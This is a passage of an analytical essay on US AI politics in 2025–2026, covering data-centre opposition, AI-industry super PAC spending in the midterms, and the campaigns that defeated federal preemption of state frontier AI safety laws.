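Opponents of data centres could still help to reduce AI risk if they began voting for politicians who support frontier AI laws, and Will Lawrence is the best example of a politician trying to persuade them to. He co-founded the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, and had been protesting against data centres since autumn 2025. On 17 September 2026, near the Mason site, he called for a federal moratorium on data centres, a pause on advanced AI development, independent safety reviews of new models and talks on an international treaty (WKAR's *Lawrence calls for pause on advanced AI development, federal jobs program* (2026)). He tells voters that developers come to small towns promising that millions will lose their jobs if all goes well, and that "if it goes poorly, we may kill everybody by accident" (Democracy Now!'s *Will Lawrence, Sunrise Movement Co-Founder,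 Elected to Congress on Anti-Data Center Platform* (2026)).

His district is one of the most evenly divided in the country, and he beat the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett. Some of his supporters look like the intense minority that AI safety campaigners want. In *AI fears are fueling progressive Democrat's campaign in Michigan's 7th Congressional District*, CBS News interviewed a Republican farmer who was backing him over the data centre, and a conservative who disagreed with many of his policies but called himself "kind of a one-issue voter".

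But their one issue was the data centre. Barrett also said he wanted to regulate AI and was looking at international treaties, so the candidates differed more clearly over data centres, which Barrett thought local officials should decide. The election is therefore weak evidence of whether voters in the district want a pause. Democrats also gained seats across the country, and Sledge (2026) accepts in *Lesson From Lansing* that the national swing helped Lawrence. Lawrence called for a pause in a swing district and still won, which may be the more useful lesson for other politicians. Those who assumed that calling for a pause would lose them many votes may now expect to lose fewer.

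According to *Incoming Congressman* (Johnson, 2026), Lawrence would keep the federal moratorium until the government properly regulates the existential risks that AI companies themselves describe. This would connect the two causes much more tightly than a local ban does, because companies that wanted to build would have a reason to accept safety rules. But once Congress passed those rules, building could resume, even though many of Lawrence's voters in Mason would still not want a data centre next door.

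## Can campaign money and votes change AI policy?

AI was an issue in many races in the 2026 midterms, the elections for Congress halfway through a president's term, including Will Lawrence's in Michigan. These were also the first midterms in which groups with opposing views on AI regulation spent heavily on candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Most of the money came from the networks of Leading the Future, which wants a light national standard, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

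### The strategy that came from crypto

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded mainly by the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's founders are among Leading the Future's largest donors, and one of Leading the Future's two leaders used to be Fairshake's spokesman. A person familiar with Fairshake told the New Yorker that its message to hostile politicians was, in summary, "we will tear you apart" (quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Crypto's strategy of lies and terror*).

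In 2024 Fairshake considered a list of prominent candidates and chose to target Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2024), drawing on the New Yorker's reporting, gives two reasons. Her primary was early, in March, and California would elect a Democrat anyway, so her defeat would not change the balance between the parties. Fairshake spent about $10 million against her, a third of what she spent on her whole campaign. Its advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency, because they only had to make her lose. Other politicians would learn from the news who had paid for the advertisements.

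The inequality from earlier shows why one defeat could influence many legislators. Take the representative who expects to lose 2,500 votes if she refuses to back an AI safety law. Suppose that backing it would lose her 1,000 votes among her other constituents, and another 10,000 if a super PAC ran advertisements against her. If she sees a 2% chance of that, the advertisements add 200 votes to her expected loss, for a total of 1,200, so she backs the law. After watching the super PAC defeat a colleague, she might put the chance at 20%. Her total expected loss then rises to 3,000 votes, so she drops the law, even though the super PAC has spent nothing in her district.

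This works only if politicians believe that the money caused the defeat, and Fairshake's record in 2024 was weaker than it looked. Porter finished third with about 15% of the vote, less than half the share of either of the top two candidates, so she would very probably have lost anyway. Fairshake also spent $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman, but the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC spent several times as much. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* quotes a person who knew of Fairshake's internal discussions and thought that, with a few exceptions, it was "just drafting off of" AIPAC. Fairshake's largest target was Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost by less than four points after the group spent $40 million, but Donald Trump carried the state by 11.

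Politicians may still have been impressed. In 2025, 18 Democratic senators voted for a law the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, which are crypto tokens tied to the value of the dollar. Some of them probably thought it was a good law, or better than no rules at all. But their party's best-known critics of crypto had just lost their elections, which gave the party an obvious reason to be more accommodating.

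### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety protocols. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, the super PAC Leading the Future made him its first target. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation", according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). He suited the group's strategy because the district is so Democratic that the winner of the primary was almost certain to win the seat, and because any state legislator considering a similar law would hear about his defeat.

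Think Big, which handles Leading the Future's spending on Democrats, spent over $8 million against Bores, according to Scripps News. Some of its early advertisements attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than his AI law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Other counts of the money on his side range from about $13 million to $19 million. Federal election records suggest the lower figure for Public First's network, while the higher one includes other groups that favour AI safeguards (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

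Bores lost on 23 June 2026. With 85% of the votes counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, had 39.1%, according to HR NEWS (2026). The governor and the retiring congressman supported Lasher, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Adding this to Leading the Future's $8 million makes the two sides' spending about equal.

Leading the Future's money may still have decided the race. If 100,000 people voted, Lasher beat Bores by about 4,000 votes, and Bores would have overtaken him if just over 2,000 of Lasher's voters had switched. Eight million dollars of advertising could plausibly have moved that many votes in a primary. But Lasher was already the favourite, so he might well have won without the advertising.

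Some of Bores's allies think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, says Bores was polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him to within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). But Leading the Future named him as its target seven months before the primary, when few voters would have known much about any state legislator, and a serious candidate would probably have gained support by June anyway. Public First's advertising must have helped too, though the attacks were probably one reason it spent so much. If so, Leading the Future's $8 million helped bring Bores nearly twice that amount in support.

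The lesson other politicians took from the race matters more to the strategy than who won. Those who looked closely saw that Bores, who had written an AI safety law, attracted more money for him than against him. They also saw that the winner, Lasher, held almost the same position on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres, so Leading the Future had beaten Bores without removing a vote for regulation. On election night Lasher said he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", meaning the two AI companies behind the spending.

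Public First did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had hoped to claim it had elected a champion of AI regulation. He thinks both networks spend partly to send signals to other politicians, with Leading the Future warning that it will target those who regulate AI without consulting the industry and Public First promising to support those who regulate it.

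*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), published the day before the primary, argued that the crypto strategy fails for AI because voters are starting to care about AI. Most people ignore crypto, so a politician who gives in to that industry loses nothing. This argument fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, but it probably explains only part of why the strategy failed in June. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, had found that AI was rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. A simpler difference between the crypto and AI campaigns is that no rival crypto company paid to defend Katie Porter.

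It is harder to tell whether the spending deterred other legislators from proposing AI bills, since someone who decides not to propose a bill usually leaves no record. The visible evidence suggests it didn't, because later in 2026 members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the strictest AI bill so far.

### Donors leave and the networks retreat

Leading the Future's defeat of Bores drove away some of its donors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given it $25 million earlier in the year and planned to give the same again. He withdrew after strong objections from OpenAI's employees, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he would not give again. He has since started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley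 and the Democrats. The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The withdrawn $25 million was about three times what Leading the Future had spent against Bores. The withdrawal is also better evidence that employees can influence an AI company's leaders than anything that followed the pickets described earlier. But by autumn Democrats looked likely to win Congress, which also gave donors a practical reason to leave a group known for attacking a Democrat. Conway's new project suggests that this reason mattered to him.

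Both networks spent much less on the general election than on the primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries and then about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Drawing on interviews with campaign-finance and industry observers, Sledge argues that this was because the companies had realised how unpopular AI had become.

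This can't be the whole explanation, because Public First retreated too. It supports the regulation that most voters want, but by 26 October it had spent only $1.1 million on the general election. TechCrunch reported that Leading the Future thought its money worked better in primaries. A group that wants allies in both parties also has good reason to stay out of the races that decide which party controls Congress.

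Leading the Future's largest exception was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

### Why win rates say little about influence

Most of the candidates each network backed won in November. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates (85%) had won when NDTV Profit reported the figures, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won.

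These rates depend heavily on which races a group enters. A group whose money had no effect would still expect about 43 winners out of 48 if it backed 40 candidates who each had a 98% chance of winning and eight in even races. It would expect about 11 out of 17 if it backed five near-certain winners and 12 candidates in even races. Both expected results are close to the real ones. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had little record on AI, so its higher rate is not evidence that it had more influence than Public First.

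Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones, where chance alone would have given about nine. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, more than on any other race, and he won. Politicians who feared Fairshake after Brown's defeat in 2024 now have less reason to fear it.

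Primaries look better for the spenders, but the same problem applies. According to White's *Election results*, crypto and AI super PACs got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. Only 72% of their money went to the winning side, probably because they spent most where the result was in doubt. In the Illinois primaries in March, the two industries spent nearly $20 million and mostly lost (Brown 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

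*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that, by the morning after the general election, the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races that news organisations had called. That does not show that the money backfired, because most of the candidates the super PACs backed in those races were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. White counted only two clear wins, and one of them went to Public First, which is on the other side of the AI argument. It had spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost to Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's AI law.

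### What money can buy

In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get better access to officials. A campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that the visitors were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices.

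Access does not necessarily change how a legislator votes. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere and two co-authors reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the results, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to push votes away from what donors wanted. Donors also tend to choose people who already agree with them. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent nearly $600,000 supporting Jimmy Panetta, a California congressman, who said after the election that federal law should preserve American innovation and competitiveness. That is close to the group's position, but he may have held this view already, and the group may have chosen him for it.

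Other politicians disagreed with the donors who supported them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who supported the state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids". Donors can probably influence the details of a bill more easily than a politician's public position on a popular subject. They may need only a meeting to get a definition narrowed or a deadline moved, and few voters will notice.

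In 2018 Kalla and Broockman also analysed 49 field experiments on whether campaign contact, such as doorstep visits, phone calls and mail, persuades voters. Their best estimate of its effect on votes in general elections was zero. Most voters have a preferred party, and by the time a campaign reaches them they have usually heard its arguments. Campaigns were more persuasive in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party, and in votes on ballot measures. Few of the experiments tested television advertising, which super PACs use heavily. In 2022 John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television advertising does win some votes, and more in races for lower offices than for president.

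This research supports Fairshake's choice of primaries and helps explain why $4.8 million could not save Graham. It is also consistent with the local votes on data centres, which the industry lost despite apparently spending far more. Even an advertising campaign that shifts the vote by several points will lose if 77% of voters start out opposed to its position.

The effect of campaign money is easiest to see in close races between candidates of the same party, because a national swing between the parties cannot explain the result. In March Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's commission on AI in the House, narrowly won her primary with more than $1.6 million in support from Public First's network. The money may well have decided the race. But her opponent was a progressive who would probably have voted for AI regulation too, so Public First may have gained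 a grateful ally rather than an extra vote for regulation.

The other case is from Los Angeles. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that describes itself as a group of workers and activists, launched in June to oppose Leading the Future and its allies. It spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzales-Torres, the fellow Democrat who beat him. This race is probably the best evidence that the group influenced a result, though Gomez had nearly lost to another Democrat in 2022. Guardrails Alliance also opposed Republicans in Montana and North Carolina who lost, but they might have lost anyway because of the national swing.

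The groups that want stricter rules also depend on industry money. Public First's nonprofit arm had raised $80 million when Scripps News examined its finances, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic barred the group from spending its gifts on elections, but gifts with that condition can still free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic may sincerely want safeguards, and it also competes with OpenAI, whose president funded the other side. Lasher could dismiss both networks because voters saw a fight between two companies. Accepting such money offsets the opponents' M in the inequality, but it makes it harder for campaigners to present themselves as a movement of ordinary voters.

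### Did AI decide the 2026 elections?

The best evidence that AI won votes is the NBC News exit poll mentioned earlier. In that poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres at least a major factor in their vote for Congress, and those voters backed Democrats over Republicans by 65% to 33%. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of all voters called the issue "crucial". Navigator, a Democratic research project, found in its polling that the share of people naming AI as a priority rose from 7% to 21%. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute even said that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

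The exit poll shows much less than this. A voter can call several things a major factor in the same election, so the 56% figure does not mean that AI outweighed anything else. Voters were more concerned about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy. Democratic candidates also spent months attacking data centres, so people who already planned to vote for them probably came to see the issue as a reason for doing so. The 65–33 split would look much the same if AI had changed nobody's vote.

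Nearly one voter in five (a third of 56%) called AI and data centres at least a major factor and still voted Republican. Some may have wanted more data centres, or backed Republicans who opposed building them.

We can roughly estimate how much AI might have mattered. Suppose one in 20 of the 23% who called AI crucial switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of it. That is about 1.2% of all voters, and since each switch counts twice, it would move the margin between the parties by about 2.3 points. This would be enough to decide several close races, but Democrats have at least 41 more seats than the 218 they need to control the House, and would probably have won it anyway. In South Carolina, Graham got 46.5% of the vote, which implies that the margin moved by more than 20 points from Trump's result in 2024. The supposed switch would explain only about a tenth of that.

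A general swing against the president's party explains more of the 2026 results than data centres do. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and this time it was also defending a war with Iran and high prices. Democrats won Republican Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and Maine as well as in states with large data-centre projects. Greg Abbott lost in Texas even after pausing grid approvals for data centres. Voters may not have believed his change of mind, since he had promised a year earlier to make Texas the "epicenter of AI development", but he could also have lost because most of them were rejecting his party.

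Public forecasts underestimated the Democrats by a little over four points, according to Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*. This error is weak evidence that a new issue such as AI helped them, because polls have missed by similar amounts in elections without a new issue, and voters who cared about AI could tell a pollster whom they supported as easily as anyone else.

Navigator's figures are more useful to campaigners because they show a change in the share of people who name AI as a priority. The rise from 7% to 21% is large, though about four in five people still did not name it. The rise coincided with the Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the fight over data centres, so it is not clear how much of it concerns frontier AI. A better test of whether AI wins elections would compare Democrats who campaigned on it with Democrats in similar seats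 who did not. An exit poll that asks voters for their reasons cannot replace this comparison.

Politicians may still act on the simpler story. After Ohio's governor lost in 1905, other politicians feared the Anti-Saloon League, even though he had other troubles. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) quotes Bores calling an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". Bores has an interest in saying so, but Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works on technology, also thought that her party's messages on AI had put voters off. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. If they do, q has risen, and campaigners have gained influence whether or not AI changed many votes.

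### What the winners promised

Many of the winners made promises about AI, but few were about frontier models. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio with hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and to demand federal standards for transparency and accountability in generative AI. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Rutinel will join Congress with Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety law. They are probably Public First's most valuable winners, since most members of Congress have never drafted a law on AI.

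Some Democratic leaders on the left have gone further. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a possible presidential candidate, told supporters on election night that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own work risked human extinction. Lau and colleagues report that a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus already has more than two dozen House members from both parties. Membership requires little of a politician, but it gives campaigners a list of people to brief.

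The Democrats still cannot pass an ordinary law alone, because they are short of 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto bills. Trump cannot run again, so he has little to fear from voters himself. Because 41 senators are enough to stop a bill, Leading the Future's poor results in competitive races matter less than they seem to. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A group that wants to keep current policy can still do so after losing most of its contested races, provided it keeps enough allies in safe seats.

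Without the president's support, a majority in Congress can still use its committees to summon company executives and demand documents. Senator Ed Markey has promised that Democrats will issue a large number of subpoenas. Hearings could reveal what companies knew about their own safety incidents, which would give campaigners new material. The Senate can also refuse to confirm Trump's nominees to run agencies. Trump needs Congress to pass spending bills every year, so Democrats could demand AI measures in return, though they will have many other demands.

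The states may move first. Democrats gained six governorships and now hold 30, and they took full control of government in six more states. Where they control both the governorship and the legislature, they can pass an AI law without any Republican votes, but Congress could override it. Most of the fight over preemption is about whether Congress should.

In Washington, much depends on Republican senators who face re-election in 2028. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it will spend again in that election, while Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose candidates the industry backs. Graham's defeat gives these senators some reason to distance themselves from AI companies. But if they think she lost because of the war and high prices, they may decide they can safely wait for a better election year.

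## How did campaigners stop Congress from blocking state AI laws?

In 2025, when Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, the AI industry's allies twice asked Congress to override state AI laws and failed both times. The first defeat is probably the biggest win campaigners for AI safeguards have had in Washington.

### A ten-year ban in the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. In May 2025 Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, put a ten-year version into Trump's tax and spending bill, which Republicans could pass by simple majority. The House passed the bill before most opponents had noticed the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she had not known the moratorium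 was in it, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

The Senate's Byrd Rule prevents budget reconciliation bills from including measures that are mainly about policy rather than the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium on state AI laws a condition of federal funding. States would have to pause those laws to get a share of $500 million in new broadband funding. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the commerce secretary could use the condition to withhold other broadband money too, and so bind every state. The rewrite satisfied the Senate's rules, but some Republicans now had another reason to object, because the grants were popular in their states (Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025)).

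Supporters of the moratorium argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and still stay ahead of China. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed it, as did Trump's main AI adviser, David Sacks. Anthropic opposed it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in the New York Times.

Opponents of the provision blocking state AI laws had very different reasons. Forty state attorneys general opposed it, and a group of them complained that Congress was offering nothing to replace the laws it would block. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Trump's former press secretary Sarah Huckabee Sanders, defended the states' power to protect their citizens. Parents whose children had died after online harms asked senators to remove the provision. Songwriters wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitations of their voices, and unions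 wanted states to be able to protect workers. Conservative populists such as the podcaster Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis called the provision an "AI amnesty" for companies that many on the right accused of silencing conservatives. Groups concerned with AI safety, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), helped bring these opponents together.

### How the compromise fell apart

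Deleting the moratorium took a simple majority in the Senate, so if all 47 Democrats voted to delete it, they needed four of the 53 Republicans to join them. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reports that four Republicans had openly opposed it from early on. One of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who has long worked on children's online safety.

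On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed a weaker version with Cruz. It would last five years, and it would exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and performers' names, voices and likenesses. She also hoped that Cruz would help to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

That evening Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, published *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis of the new text. They pointed out that it exempted these laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so AI companies bear nearly all of its burden, and a court would probably find that it failed the test. Their reading depended partly on a comma, which suggested that the condition applied to every law on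 the list, not only the last. They accepted that other readings were possible, but expected companies to sue whichever reading was right. The R Street Institute defended the deal, arguing that it only added named examples to an existing exemption for general laws.

On Monday campaign groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders, and more than 130 organisations made the same objection in a letter. Bannon and Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. Blackburn wanted the "burden" clause removed and Cruz refused, according to IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*. That night she joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, 1 July.

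The moratorium had much more support than the near-unanimous vote to delete it suggests. Even Cruz voted against it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* that the one dissenter, Thom Tillis, was voting against every amendment on principle. Mowshowitz also relays a claim by Neil Chilson, a policy analyst, that the vote let senators save face once they knew the moratorium would lose. A vote on the compromise while Blackburn still supported it would probably have been close.

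### Which pressure mattered most?

Democrats were always going to oppose the moratorium, so pressure on a few Republicans mattered most, and it came largely from their own side. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that Thierer himself blamed Republican "animus" towards Big Tech. Blackburn had particular reasons to listen. Tennessee has a large music industry, and five weeks later she announced that she was running for governor, so she would soon need the votes of Bannon's listeners. She had good reason to believe that these voters cared, so q was high in the earlier inequality.

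Republican leaders also had few votes to spare. The whole bill passed the Senate by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and then the House by 218 to 214. Greene had said she would vote against it if the moratorium stayed in. Two members switching sides would have defeated it in the House, so it made little sense to risk Trump's main legislation over one clause.

Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, which is plausible but uncertain. Three other Republicans, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, had rebelled, and Susan Collins co-sponsored the deletion. Those four and every Democrat would have been enough to pass the deletion without Blackburn. But some of the four might have accepted the deal if Blackburn, the Senate's best-known defender of child-safety laws, had stood by it.

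Transformer credits Encode, ARI and the Institute for Law & AI with much of the result, and says Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. The legal analysis is an unusually good example of expertise having an effect. It took two lawyers a few hours at most, and it reached a senator who wanted to know whether the text did what she had been told it did. It was probably not essential, since the 130 organisations might have spotted the same clause without it.

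But Transformer also argues that this was a victory for opponents of the technology companies more than for AI safety, and that a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks would have passed. Blackburn's behaviour supports this, since she was willing to let Congress block frontier safety laws for five years as long as it spared the laws she cared about. Small concessions like this can split a broad coalition, and this one nearly did. If Cruz had agreed to drop the "burden" clause, Blackburn would probably have kept to the deal, and campaigners for frontier AI laws would have needed another Republican ally.

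### The defence bill

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Trump had taken no specific position in public that summer, and Davis claims to have texted him advice to stay neutral. This time Trump publicly backed Scalise, writing that there must be "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

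Much the same coalition formed again, with 36 attorneys general writing to Congress. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. His failure suggests that Trump's silence did not cause the first attempt to fail. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could block it, which they could not do in the summer.

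A weakness of both proposals was that they would have overridden state laws without replacing them with federal rules. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, the second defeat may have been the more serious one for the industry. Companies had responded to the first by preparing for elections. In August 2025, technology firms and investors pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, including Leading the Future.

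### Pressure from the executive branch

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 nine days after Scalise gave up. Besides the litigation task force and the threat to broadband money described earlier, the order told the commerce secretary to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that conflict with national policy. Congress had refused to make broadband money depend on a state's AI laws, and Trump was now trying to do so without Congress. In the order, he objected that state laws differ from one another, reach beyond state borders, and sometimes force "ideological bias" into models.

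Their main example was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in areas such as housing, jobs and education. They argued that it might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating groups differently (Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceiving consumers, proposed a policy statement based on the same idea. Under the proposal, if a state requires a model to give untruthful answers, a company cannot obey both the state and the FTC, so federal law overrides the state's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Even if the theory is right, it would be hard to apply to a law that only requires developers to publish safety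 plans, because such a law does not change a model's answers.

By then Colorado had backed down. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the act, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added urgency, but they were not the only cause. Companies had lobbied against the act from the beginning. Polis had signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it, and they had already postponed it once.

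The administration has had mixed results elsewhere. A White House letter helped to stop Doug Fiefia's safety bill in Utah, which has a Republican legislature. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although the technology trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it. Both governors are Democrats with little to gain from pleasing Trump. The order seems to have worked best where state politicians already had other reasons to give way.

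In March 2026 the White House also sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". No statute has followed.

### Why blocking is easier than enacting

In the fights over preemption, campaigners had the advantage that AI companies usually have, because their opponents needed to pass a new law. A hypothetical bill that must get through five stages, with an independent 70% chance at each, has about a 17% chance of passing. Opponents who halve its chance at any one stage reduce that to about 8%. To give the bill an even chance of passing, supporters would have to raise its chance at every stage to about 87%.

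People who want to stop a bill don't need to agree about anything else. Mowshowitz argues that a campaign against a bad bill can raise every objection that anyone has, while a campaign for a good one has to persuade people of the reasons that matter. He found that hardly anyone had mentioned existential risk in the public argument over the moratorium. Bannon, the unions and the songwriters could all oppose the moratorium, but they would have struggled to write an AI law together. Blackburn's own bills met the same difficulty. She argued that Congress should pass the Kids Online Safety Act before it blocked state laws. A year and a half later, the states still had their laws, but Congress had not passed the Act.

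The populists who had helped to defeat the moratorium could not get mandatory testing of AI models, even though a presidential order needs only the president's signature. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's loyal supporters, including Bannon, urged him in an open letter to test and approve powerful AI models before their release. Many people in Washington thought he was about to sign an order on AI, but he pulled out after technology executives objected, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). In early June he signed an order that set up voluntary reviews.

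After campaigners block a law, their opponents may try again. Within days of the 99–1 vote, Guthrie promised to keep working on preemption, and campaigners had to win again five months later.

### California, New York and Illinois

Campaigners protected the states' power to pass AI laws. Bills can be blocked at fewer points in the states than in Congress, because most state legislatures can pass them by simple majority. But a governor can still veto a bill, so a company that opposes it needs to persuade only one person to block it.

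California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to be able to shut them down, hire outside auditors every year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, had already dropped a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for false statements to the state. Large parts of the industry still fought it "with all their might", in the words of AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone was using them for something risky.

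Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended an approach based mainly on transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took that approach, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. To get the bill signed, Wiener gave up the shutdown requirement and the general duty of care. He also dropped a later proposal for audits that would have started in 2030.

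New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, went through a similar process. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, had urged legislators to withdraw it. Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. They dropped the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since adopted its own frontier safety law, SB 315.

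The California and New York laws do not let either state stop a dangerous release, and each company still decides for itself what counts as safe enough. But developers can now be fined for breaking promises that used to be voluntary, and incident reports give officials information they did not have before. Campaigners also got two laws instead of none. Both governors signed within six months of the Senate's vote, and if the compromise had passed, they would have had to weigh the laws against their states' broadband money.

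### The FRONTIER Act and the case for one rule

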